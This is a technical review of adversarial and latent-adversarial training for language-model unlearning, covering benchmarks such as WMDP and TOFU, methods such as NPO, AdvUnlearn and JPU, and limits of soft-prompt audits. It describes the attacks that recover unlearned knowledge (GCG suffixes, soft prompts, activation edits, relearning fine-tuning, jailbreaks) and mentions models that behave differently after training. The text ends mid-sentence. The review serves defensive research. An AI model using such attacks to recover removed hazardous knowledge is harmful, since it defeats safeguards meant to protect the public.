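# Adversarial and latent-adversarial training in language model unlearning

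## Unlearning objectives and the attacks that undo them

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. For a large language model, that part may be one person's records, a series of novels, or technical knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Developers usually unlearn by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small amount of text. The resulting model often seems to have forgotten the material when questioned normally, but a reworded question, a small edit to its internal activations, or a short period of retraining can bring the knowledge back. Adversarial training tries to fix this by simulating such attacks during unlearning and training the model to withstand them. When the simulated attacks edit activations instead of input text, the method is called latent adversarial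 training.

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, cites copyright suits over training text and Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Safety is a separate motive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposes that companies remove hazardous knowledge from a model before serving it to the public, so that users who get past the model's refusals still can't obtain that knowledge.

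Deleting the unwanted texts and retraining from scratch is the obvious way to satisfy the definition, but it takes too much computation. Pretraining Meta's Llama2-7b took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning made the model unlearn the Harry Potter books. Developers would also have to retrain repeatedly as new deletion requests arrived. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who request deletion 31 days apart, under a rule that gives the developer 30 days to meet each request, so one retraining cannot cover both. Retraining also requires finding the texts. A single fact may come from many documents, as *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) observes, and outsiders cannot search the pretraining data of most open models.

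The retrained model therefore serves mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less compute. When the target is a whole field, such as dangerous virology, even that standard is hard to produce, because nobody can list every text the model learned the field from. Researchers then require only that the model fail questions about the field and still answer other questions correctly.

### Forget loss and retain loss

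The usual setup has two bodies of text. The forget set $D_f$ holds the knowledge that should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds text on which the model should behave as before. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which start at their pretrained values. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the target knowledge disappears. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model's other abilities decline, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much this loss counts. Without the retain loss, the problem has useless solutions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

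The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on retain-set text or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's, which measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. In both cases, the retain set covers only a small sample of what the model can do, and Jin and colleagues warn that a sample unlike the original training data can itself distort the model.

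The oldest forget loss reverses training. A language model learns by raising the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that it assigns to the true continuation $y$ of a text $x$. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the forget set, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Eldan and Russinovich give an example of how this also harms the model's general language ability. If Harry introduces himself in the novels with the words "My name is", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" next mostly damages its grasp of how people give their names and removes little of its knowledge of the plot. Predicting most tokens in a novel likewise takes only knowledge of English.

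Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple classifier and found that the gradient keeps a constant size even when the model already gives an answer almost no probability, so every further step moves the weights about as far as the last. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops toward zero and the model writes gibberish. In one of their experiments, which aimed to remove 1% of a small data set, forgetting was best after the sixth gradient step and deteriorated sharply afterward. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

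Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair and puts the forget-set answer there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO},\beta}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

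The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient with one change, a weight on each example:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1, so the first step of NPO is gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight shrinks toward zero and the example gradually stops affecting the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, an answer of 100 tokens that are each half as likely as before has a probability ratio of $2^{-100}$. The tenth root of that ratio is $2^{-10}$, which gives a weight of about 0.002. An answer of ten tokens with the same loss per token has a weight of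 about 0.67, so long answers drop out of training much earlier than short ones.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Adding a retain loss preserved general ability and, to their surprise, also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because the model kept its usual phrasing and lost only the specific facts.

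NPO can fail by shifting probability from the forget-set answer to paraphrases of it, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the answer loses goes to other outputs. Some other forget losses act on the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for instance, pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a random vector.

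### The test beds

In Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter task, a model must lose the ability to continue passages from the novels or answer questions about them, while keeping its scores on common benchmarks. Forgetting is hard to measure precisely here because the web is full of Harry Potter material, and nobody knows how much a model would have learned from it without the books. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing the facts. They generated 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10%. Because these authors exist nowhere else, a researcher can train the ideal comparison model, one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. The "forget quality" score is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with this ideal, and a high value means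 that the test found no significant difference between them. A second score, "model utility," covers the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real text from the Harry Potter books and from BBC news articles published after August 2023. Its six criteria are word-for-word reproduction, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal whether a text was in the training data, preserved ability, and how well the method handles large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people. It supplies only the targets, so whoever runs the unlearning must produce the training text, for example by having the model write down what it knows. More than half of RWKU's 13,131 test questions are adversarial, with tricks such as role play or asking the question in reverse.

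WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the main benchmark for measuring hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues assembled 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions target precursors and neighbors of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. Guessing scores 25%, so that is the target for an unlearned model. Researchers check for side effects with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses this setup, training on WMDP's own forget texts with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Li and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model can also fail to pick the right letter while the fact remains in its weights.

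### What an attacker can touch

Attacks on an unlearned model differ first in which part of the system the attacker can reach. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on the input from "tampering" with activations or weights.

Anyone who can prompt an unlearned model can attack it, and sometimes rewording a question is enough to recover the forgotten answer. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling that could not say who wrote Harry Potter, but named her when asked who created the magical world containing Diagon Alley. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used automated attack, appends a string of tokens to the question. It uses a model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens that should make the forgotten answer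 more likely, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The search requires access to a model's weights, but the resulting string can be tried on a different model. Yuan and colleagues also consider an attacker who tunes the string on the original model and then adds it to the unlearned model's prompt.

Evaluators cannot try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The worst answer that testers get from a model by prompting it is therefore only a lower bound on how bad its answers can be.

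A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that need not match any tokens in the model's vocabulary. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can feed in vectors directly and tune them by gradient descent. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) demonstrates this on Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the model ordinarily answered Sarah and Tom, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Shankar and colleagues list soft prompts among the tools of a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the model's architecture but lacks its weights. That seems to understate the access involved, because the attacker needs gradients from the model and an interface that accepts vectors, neither of which a chat window provides.

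An attacker can also edit activations inside the network. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. An attacker who controls the computation can add a vector to the stream at any layer, chosen to make the model produce the forgotten answer. This requires having the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because they leaked.

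Changing the weights themselves is the most familiar form of tampering. In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material. Fan and colleagues express it as a search for a change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\mathrm{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta;\, D_f')$$

where $D_f'$ is a small part of the forget set; their opening example uses as few as 20 texts. Attackers without any such material can fine-tune on harmless text or prune away some of the weights, and Che and colleagues include both in their tests. Two groups of people can alter weights. Holders of open weights may do as they like. Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service can only upload training examples and query the resulting model, and the company has the chance to inspect what they upload, or to run unlearning again after the customer's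 training and before it serves the model.

A probe is a small model trained to read information, such as the correct answer to a question, from a larger model's hidden states without changing the larger model. Li and colleagues used linear probes to check their own method. If a simple classifier can still extract the answers, the knowledge remains in the model and has only stopped reaching the output. Probing requires access to the hidden states, which developers, auditors with inside access and holders of open weights have, but ordinary users do not.

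These kinds of access do not form a simple ranking. A fine-tuning customer can change the weights without seeing any activations, while a holder of open weights can mount every attack described here. Che and colleagues argue that attacks on activations are relevant even to a model that stays behind a company's interface. They draw an analogy with buildings, which engineers design for several times the expected load. Tests should likewise apply more stress than deployment will, they argue, partly because tampering may expose weaknesses that some future prompt could exploit.

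### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites research that likens fine-tuning to a wrapper around capabilities that stay in place. Nothing in the plain unlearning objective pushes training to change those underlying capabilities, since it scores the model only on forget-set text, with the text, activations and weights all unaltered. Adversarial training also scores the model when any of these is altered.

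The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defense its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the change $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most. The trainer then solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights to lower the loss under that change. If the trainer gets this loss close to zero, no attack within $S$ succeeds, but this doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside $S$.

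Unlearning fits into this form once the forget loss takes the place of $L$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \ell_f(\theta, \delta;\, x, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss is low when the knowledge is gone, so an attacker who maximizes it is trying to bring the knowledge back. With the gradient-ascent loss, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the true answer more likely, and the trainer then makes that answer less likely while the perturbation is in place. The retain term here is computed without an attacker and still measures ordinary behavior. Methods differ in where they apply $\delta$, which can alter the input or be added to the residual stream or the weights. When it is added to the weights, as in the version by Fan and colleagues, a single $\delta$ serves the whole forget set and the maximum moves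 outside the average. If the attacker only reads, the inner problem is to train the best probe, and the probe's parameters replace $\delta$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for a perturbation of the activations goes as follows. The attacker starts from a small or random $\delta$, runs the model, and computes how the forget loss would change with each component of $\delta$. The attacker then takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

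$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{S}\big(\delta + \alpha\, \nabla_{\delta}\, \ell_f\big)$$

If a step takes $\delta$ outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi_S$ returns it to the set. When the limit is on the vector's length, the projection shrinks the vector back to length $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel separately, and so used only the sign of each gradient component. After a fixed number of attack steps, the trainer holds $\delta$ constant, updates the weights once, and repeats the process with new text. This method doesn't work directly on prompts because tokens are discrete and no small step leads from one to another, so prompt attacks rely on searches like GCG.

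PGD can miss the worst perturbation, in which case the model is trained against too weak an attack. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that this was rare in their setting. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima of the loss, nearly all with similar values. They conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Their networks classified small images, though, so the conjecture may not hold for perturbations to a language model's activations or weights.

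The most important choice is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the maximum size of $\delta$. If the budget is very small, the attacker can do almost nothing, and training reduces to plain unlearning with more computation. If it is very large, the attacker can overwrite the activations and produce an answer that depends little on what the model had stored, so training damages the model to suppress something the attacker put there. Image perturbations should be too small for people to notice, but there is no equivalent guide for hidden activations or weights. Sheshadri and colleagues set their limits by trying a range of values and comparing the results.

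## Training against adversarial prompts

Most people who could attack an unlearned model can only type prompts to it. The Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which Yuan and colleagues built on GCG, automates what such an attacker would try. It searches for a suffix $q$ of $n$ tokens that makes the forgotten answer $y$ as likely as possible when the suffix follows a question $x$:

$$\min_{q \in \{1,\dots,V\}^n}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(y_i \mid x, q, y_{<i}\big)$$

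Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The search optimizes a single suffix over several questions at once, so that the suffix may also work on other questions.

The team used NPO to produce ten unlearned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to forget a different target from RWKU. They optimized some suffixes on the unlearned copies and others on the original model, which an attacker can download if it is public. They also varied what the attacker knew. Some attackers had the test questions. Others knew only the target and optimized their suffixes on questions that GPT-4 wrote about it. The rest knew neither and used questions about different targets.

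The attack worked best when the attacker had the unlearned model and the test questions. It worked less well when the attacker knew less, but it still recovered more than a fixed set of tricky questions from GPT-4. Suffixes from the original model worked almost as well as those from the unlearned one, and better when the attacker knew only the target. This is probably because a short fine-tuning run leaves the two models responding to strange inputs in much the same way. Keeping the unlearned weights secret therefore offers little protection if the original model is public.

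Yuan and colleagues report that they recovered the knowledge in 55.2% of questions without access to the unlearned model (their introduction gives 54%). This figure may instead be a ROUGE-L recall score, the measure they plot, which is how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. The largest gain from adding a suffix was 15.25 points, so if 55.2% is one of these scores, plain questions already scored about 40% and the suffix accounts for only a minor part of the recovered knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that much unlearned knowledge returns without any search when a prompt emphasizes the relevant keywords. Methods that avoid this problem tend to disrupt the model's handling of every token in the prompt, which destroys other abilities too.

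The natural defense is to run the attacker during training and teach the model to withstand the attacks it finds. But a full token search at every training step takes a lot of compute, so researchers have instead let the attacker adjust vectors rather than tokens, or have altered prompts from an existing collection.

### AdvUnlearn: a learned prompt in the training loop

The clearest example of the vector approach comes from image generation. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from drawing chosen things, such as nudity or churches, even under attack. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which a second network, the UNet, uses to predict the noise.

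Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)$ be the noise that the model predicts for a half-finished image $x_t$ and a prompt $c$, and let $\theta_0$ be the original weights. The attacker looks for a prompt $c'$ that makes the unlearned model predict what the original would have predicted for the forbidden concept $c_e$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid c_e)\big\|^2$$

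The trainer then updates the weights with that prompt in place:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_r}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid c)\big\|^2$$

The forget loss $\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}$ comes from an earlier method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), which trains the model to steer away from a concept. The other term is a retain loss over a set $C_r$ of 243 harmless prompts such as "a photo of" some object. The attacker and trainer alternate as in the min-max objective, but their losses are not exact opposites. In each of 1,000 iterations, the attacker places a random vector in front of the prompt and improves that vector over 30 gradient steps. The trainer then makes one update, using five of the retain prompts.

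The team tested the results with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack on prompts that they had not used in training. The table shows the results for nudity. FID measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | Part of the model trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with an attacker, no retain loss | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
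| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding an attacker to ESD training made the model harder to attack but noticeably reduced image quality. Adding a retain loss restored most of the quality but removed most of the protection. The team achieved a large gain in robustness with a small loss in quality only when they trained the text encoder instead of the UNet. Plain ESD on the text encoder was the hardest to attack, but its images were so poor that the low attack success rate means little.

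The balance also depended on the retain loss. Increasing its weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 raised attack success from about 13% to 37%. Using a language model to filter nudity-related prompts out of the retain set lowered attack success from 38% to 21%, because the unfiltered set had been restoring some of what the forget loss removed. Using an attacker that took one step instead of 30 cut the time per iteration from 79 seconds to 12, but attack success rose to 29%.

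The trained text encoder also worked in other image generators without further training. It lowered attack success from 96% to 16% in the closely related Stable Diffusion v1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in the less similar DreamShaper. But training left the UNet unchanged, so it keeps whatever ability it had to draw the concept, and the protection depends on the encoder not producing embeddings that elicit it.

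AdvUnlearn did worse against CCE (circumventing concept erasure), which succeeded 39% of the time for nudity. For churches, CCE succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 6% for UnlearnDiffAtk. In CCE, the attacker collects several pictures of the forbidden concept and learns a new input vector that represents them. Zhang and colleagues observe that the technique behind CCE can represent objects that were absent from the model's training data. A successful attack may therefore show either that the concept survived unlearning or that the attacker reintroduced it. The same uncertainty applies to learned prompts for language models.

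### JPU: attacks drawn from the current model

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, kept their attacker in ordinary text. Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning, defends a chat model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into answering harmful requests. They began by examining a model that had already undergone unlearning against such requests. In its middle layers, successful jailbreaks mostly activated parameters that the unlearning had not touched. In later layers, the jailbreaks' activity increasingly followed the same routes as an undisguised harmful request. The team calls such a route a jailbreak path and writes the training problem as

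$$\min_\theta \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(\Phi(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_u(D_r)$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker's way of producing prompts, $\Phi(x)$ is the path that prompt $x$ activates, $\mathcal{L}_p$ penalizes harmful paths, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the retain loss.

JPU approximates the inner maximum by selecting prompts. It starts with a collection of 200 jailbreak templates and strategies, samples from it at each iteration, and measures how unlikely the current model is to refuse each prompt. It discards prompts that the model already refuses, keeps the rest, and creates altered versions of them. Training therefore always uses attacks that succeed against the current model.

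To find the path, the method starts from the model's score for opening its reply with "Sure", a common sign that a jailbreak has worked. It traces backward through the feed-forward layers, rating each neuron by its weight, its activation and the gradient. It subtracts the same rating for harmless text and keeps the connections that score highest. Training on the attacks changes only those connections. It teaches the model to refuse and moves its hidden states toward those of a safe response, while a retain loss preserves its ordinary abilities.

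On Llama-2-7B-Chat, JPU cut the success rate of a mixture of six jailbreak methods from 21.2% to 4.4%, compared with 8.2% for the best competing defense. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 11.5% to 0.6%, even though Wang and colleagues left optimized attacks such as GCG out of the training collection. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and the model refused fewer harmless questions than before. The gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were smaller. The success rate of the mixture fell from 16.4% to 12.2%, and two competing defenses did better than JPU on one of the other tests.

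The most useful experiment for designing a training attacker compared JPU with a version that kept its attack collection fixed. The fixed version did worse with every collection tested, including the most varied one. A model can learn to resist a given list of prompts and remain vulnerable to others, so the attacker has to adapt as training proceeds.

JPU is nonetheless weak evidence about forgetting. It trains the model to refuse, and its tests measure how often the model complies, so a model that still held all the dangerous information could score perfectly. AdvUnlearn comes closer to the unlearning problem, but it protects an image generator. A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no language model method that unlearns directly against a learned soft prompt. The nearest candidate, *AGT^AO* (2026), has an inner attacker that tries to recover forgotten knowledge, but the attacker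 perturbs hidden activations rather than a soft prompt. Other recent methods have nested loops but no attacker. The inner loop of *BLADE* (2026), for example, trains on the retain set to repair the damage from the last forgetting step.

### Soft prompts can supply the answer

Training a language model against soft prompts avoids the slow search over tokens, but a soft prompt can succeed even when the model contains none of the knowledge the attack is meant to extract.

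Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed this using TOFU's invented authors. They compared models that had never seen these authors, models fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuned models that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods. For each question, they added a soft prompt and tuned it until the model gave the correct answer, doubling the number of vectors in the prompt whenever 3,000 steps were not enough. If unlearning worked, the unlearned models should have needed longer prompts than the fine-tuned ones.

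On Llama 2, the model that had never seen the authors needed an average of 3.07 vectors, the fine-tuned model needed 2.95, and the unlearned models needed between 3.06 and 3.40. Statistical tests found no significant difference between any pair. The number of vectors varied widely from question to question, which makes small differences hard to detect, but the averages were also close. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

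The model that was never trained on the invented authors had no facts about them to recall, so its answers must have come from the prompt. To confirm this, Chen and colleagues tried to elicit strings of random characters, which no model could have memorized. They got a string of 150 characters with one soft token and more than 400 characters with ten. Some attempts failed and had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

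This is possible because one input vector can hold far more information than the string contains. The team drew each character from 94 options, so a random string of 150 characters contains about 980 bits. An input vector for Llama-2-7B has 4,096 components, which take up about 65,000 bits at the usual 16 bits each. The optimizer must still find an encoding that makes the model output the string. An ordinary token holds far less, because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token therefore conveys at most 15 bits, and a 20-token suffix at most 300. That is enough to spell out a short name, so token attacks can also supply answers, but they have less room and the search is harder.

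Chen and colleagues compare their attack to prompt tuning, an established way of adapting a model to a task by training a soft prompt without changing the model's weights. Prompt tuning normally fits one prompt to many examples, whereas their attack fits one prompt to a single example and then tests whether the model reproduces that example, so success is unsurprising. They warn against concluding from such success that an unlearning method is broken.

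### Testing on questions the attacker has not seen

The remedy is the one that machine learning uses for overfitting in general. The attacker tunes one soft prompt $s$ on some of the forgotten questions, $A$, and the tester then measures accuracy on other questions, $B$:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \sum_{(x,y) \in A} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, s), \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{Acc}_B(\theta, s^*)$$

Tuning a prompt on $A$ does not use the answers in $B$. If the prompt improves accuracy on $B$, it has probably restored access to knowledge still stored in the model.

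*Soft Prompt Threats* ran this test on the Harry Potter model with its own 55 questions. It tuned the prompt to produce an agreeable opening to the reply, without the answer, so that tuning did not reveal the answers even to the training questions. When simply asked, the original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. A prompt tuned on a quarter of the questions recovered answers to 28.6% of the rest, and one tuned and tested on all 55 recovered 30.9%. The small gap between these last two scores suggests that the prompt was bringing out stored knowledge.

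The 28.6% figure is less reliable than it appears because it is the best of several configurations and corresponds to about 12 of 42 questions. When the researchers tuned the prompt on half of the questions, the best held-out score fell to 17.9%, or about 5 of 28. Longer prompts also did worse on held-out questions, which is a sign of overfitting. A question counted as solved if the correct answer appeared even once in the outputs from 100 attack steps, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Drawing 100 ordinary samples per question, at the best of five randomness settings, recovered 27.8% without any attack on the input. The Harry Potter model clearly kept some of its knowledge, but ordinary sampling showed this almost as well as the soft prompt did.

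Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, ran a similar test in which the attack was less successful. They edited models to give wrong answers about which sport an athlete plays and about other facts. Some edits changed only the layers where the model looks up facts, some changed the components with the greatest direct effect on the output, and some changed the whole model. They then tuned soft prompts to restore the correct answers for half of the edited facts and tested the prompts on the other half. For most tasks and models, the prompts did not restore the correct answers for the held-out facts.

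The exception was Gemma-2-9B on the athletes. The prompts recovered more than 60% of held-out answers after edits to the output components, but less than 40% after edits to the lookup layers or the whole model. Guessing among the three sports would be right about 33% of the time. In this case the held-out test distinguished a weak edit from stronger ones, while tuning a prompt for each question could not do so in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

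These results do not contradict the Harry Potter ones, because the tests and models differ. Guo and colleagues averaged accuracy over four prompts, whereas the Harry Potter test counted only the best of many outputs. The Harry Potter model was also easy to attack. When Chen and colleagues used it as a chatbot, reworded questions recovered all the knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned.

The test also works only if the answers are independent of one another. In another task, Guo and colleagues edited every athlete in one sport. Accuracy returned to 100% in their relearning test after every kind of edit, but they did not treat this result as valid because the athletes shared one answer. Similarly, a soft prompt trained to produce "basketball" for half of the basketball players would be right about the other half without recovering any knowledge. This problem also complicates the Dynamic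 Unlearning Attack, where different questions about one person may share names and titles. Training the attack on questions about other people gives a cleaner test.

A second safeguard is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the material and compare the results. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model in which switching off one component is meant to remove one source of knowledge. The paper uses GCG to find the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce passages from Harry Potter, then divides the length of the passage by the length of the prompt. A high ratio suggests the text is memorized, because the prompt is too short to contain it. With the Harry Potter component off, the ratio matched that of a model retrained without the books. Prompts could still extract some text, but no more than from the retrained model.

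### Choosing the attacker to train against

An overly strong attacker is a bigger problem in training than in testing, because training changes the model in response to the attack, while testing only produces a misleading score. An inner attacker that can tune a new soft prompt for every question, with no limit on the prompt's size or the number of tuning steps, effectively has too large a perturbation budget. The forget loss then stays high even after the knowledge is gone, and further training only makes the model respond less faithfully to its input.

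The training attacker in AdvUnlearn was more limited, with a small prefix, a new random start each time and 30 short steps. Even so, image quality fell sharply until the team added a retain loss. Their experiments do not show whether quality fell because the attacker was supplying the concept or because robustness itself reduced quality.

For language models, the held-out test suggests making the attacker use a single prompt for many unrelated forget-set questions. A prompt of one or two vectors has much less room to store each answer when it has to work on 400 questions, and the attacker gains more by finding something the questions have in common, such as a way around the unlearning. The trainer can check the attacker's budget on a model that never learned the material, which for TOFU can be any model older than the data set. If the attacker gets correct answers from that model too, the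 budget is too large. By this measure, three vectors tuned for 3,000 steps on a single question is too much.

The attacker's budget can also be too small. AdvUnlearn was easier to break when trained against a one-step attacker, and JPU's fixed collection left gaps that an adaptive one closed. The best budget is presumably just below the point where the attacker starts to succeed against a model that lacks the knowledge, though nobody seems to have tested this rule in unlearning.

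Yuan and colleagues designed their defense to train against changes to the model's hidden activations instead of adversarial prompts. They reasoned that a prompt can revive an answer only by changing these activations, so the training attacker can change them directly by adding a vector of limited length.

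## How targeted latent adversarial training works

The idea of attacking activations instead of inputs predates its use in unlearning. Adam Jermyn proposed it in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) for models that might behave well during training and badly afterward. He considered a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can find this flaw by trying prompts, because writing the right prompt would mean solving the problem. But if the network has an internal activation that registers the solution, an attacker who can edit activations can trigger the misbehavior by changing it directly.

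In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on image classifiers and on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their attacks were designed to make the model fail in whatever way was easiest. They suggested that attacks with a specific goal, such as eliciting harmful text, might lead to a strong unlearning method. Sheshadri and colleagues developed this version, called targeted LAT, in a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

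### Untargeted and targeted attackers

The method treats the model as two functions in a row. The layers up to the attacked one form $f_\theta$, which turns a text $x$ into activations $h = f_\theta(x)$, with one vector per token. The remaining layers form $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into probabilities for the output. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ between the two parts, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that the model produces the desired output $y$ anyway:

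$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In untargeted LAT, the attacker pushes the model away from the desired output:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In targeted LAT, the attacker pushes the model toward a particular undesirable output $\tilde{y}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

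These two attackers differ only because a language model has many possible outputs besides $y$ and $\tilde{y}$. Suppose the trainer wants a bland reply to a question about Harry Potter's best friends. An untargeted attacker can succeed by making the model write gibberish or switch languages, and training against such attacks mostly makes the model's outputs more stable. A targeted attacker succeeds only when the model names Ron and Hermione, so each update acts on the knowledge the trainer wants to remove.

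Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted attacker only had to stop the model from refusing, which a nonsensical reply does as well as a harmful one. Untargeted LAT did less damage to general ability than targeted LAT. It gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most jailbreaks, but did much worse against GCG suffixes and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

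In unlearning, the forget set supplies the undesirable output. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t_j$ of a forget-set text while the perturbation is in place. The attacker and the trainer minimize these losses:

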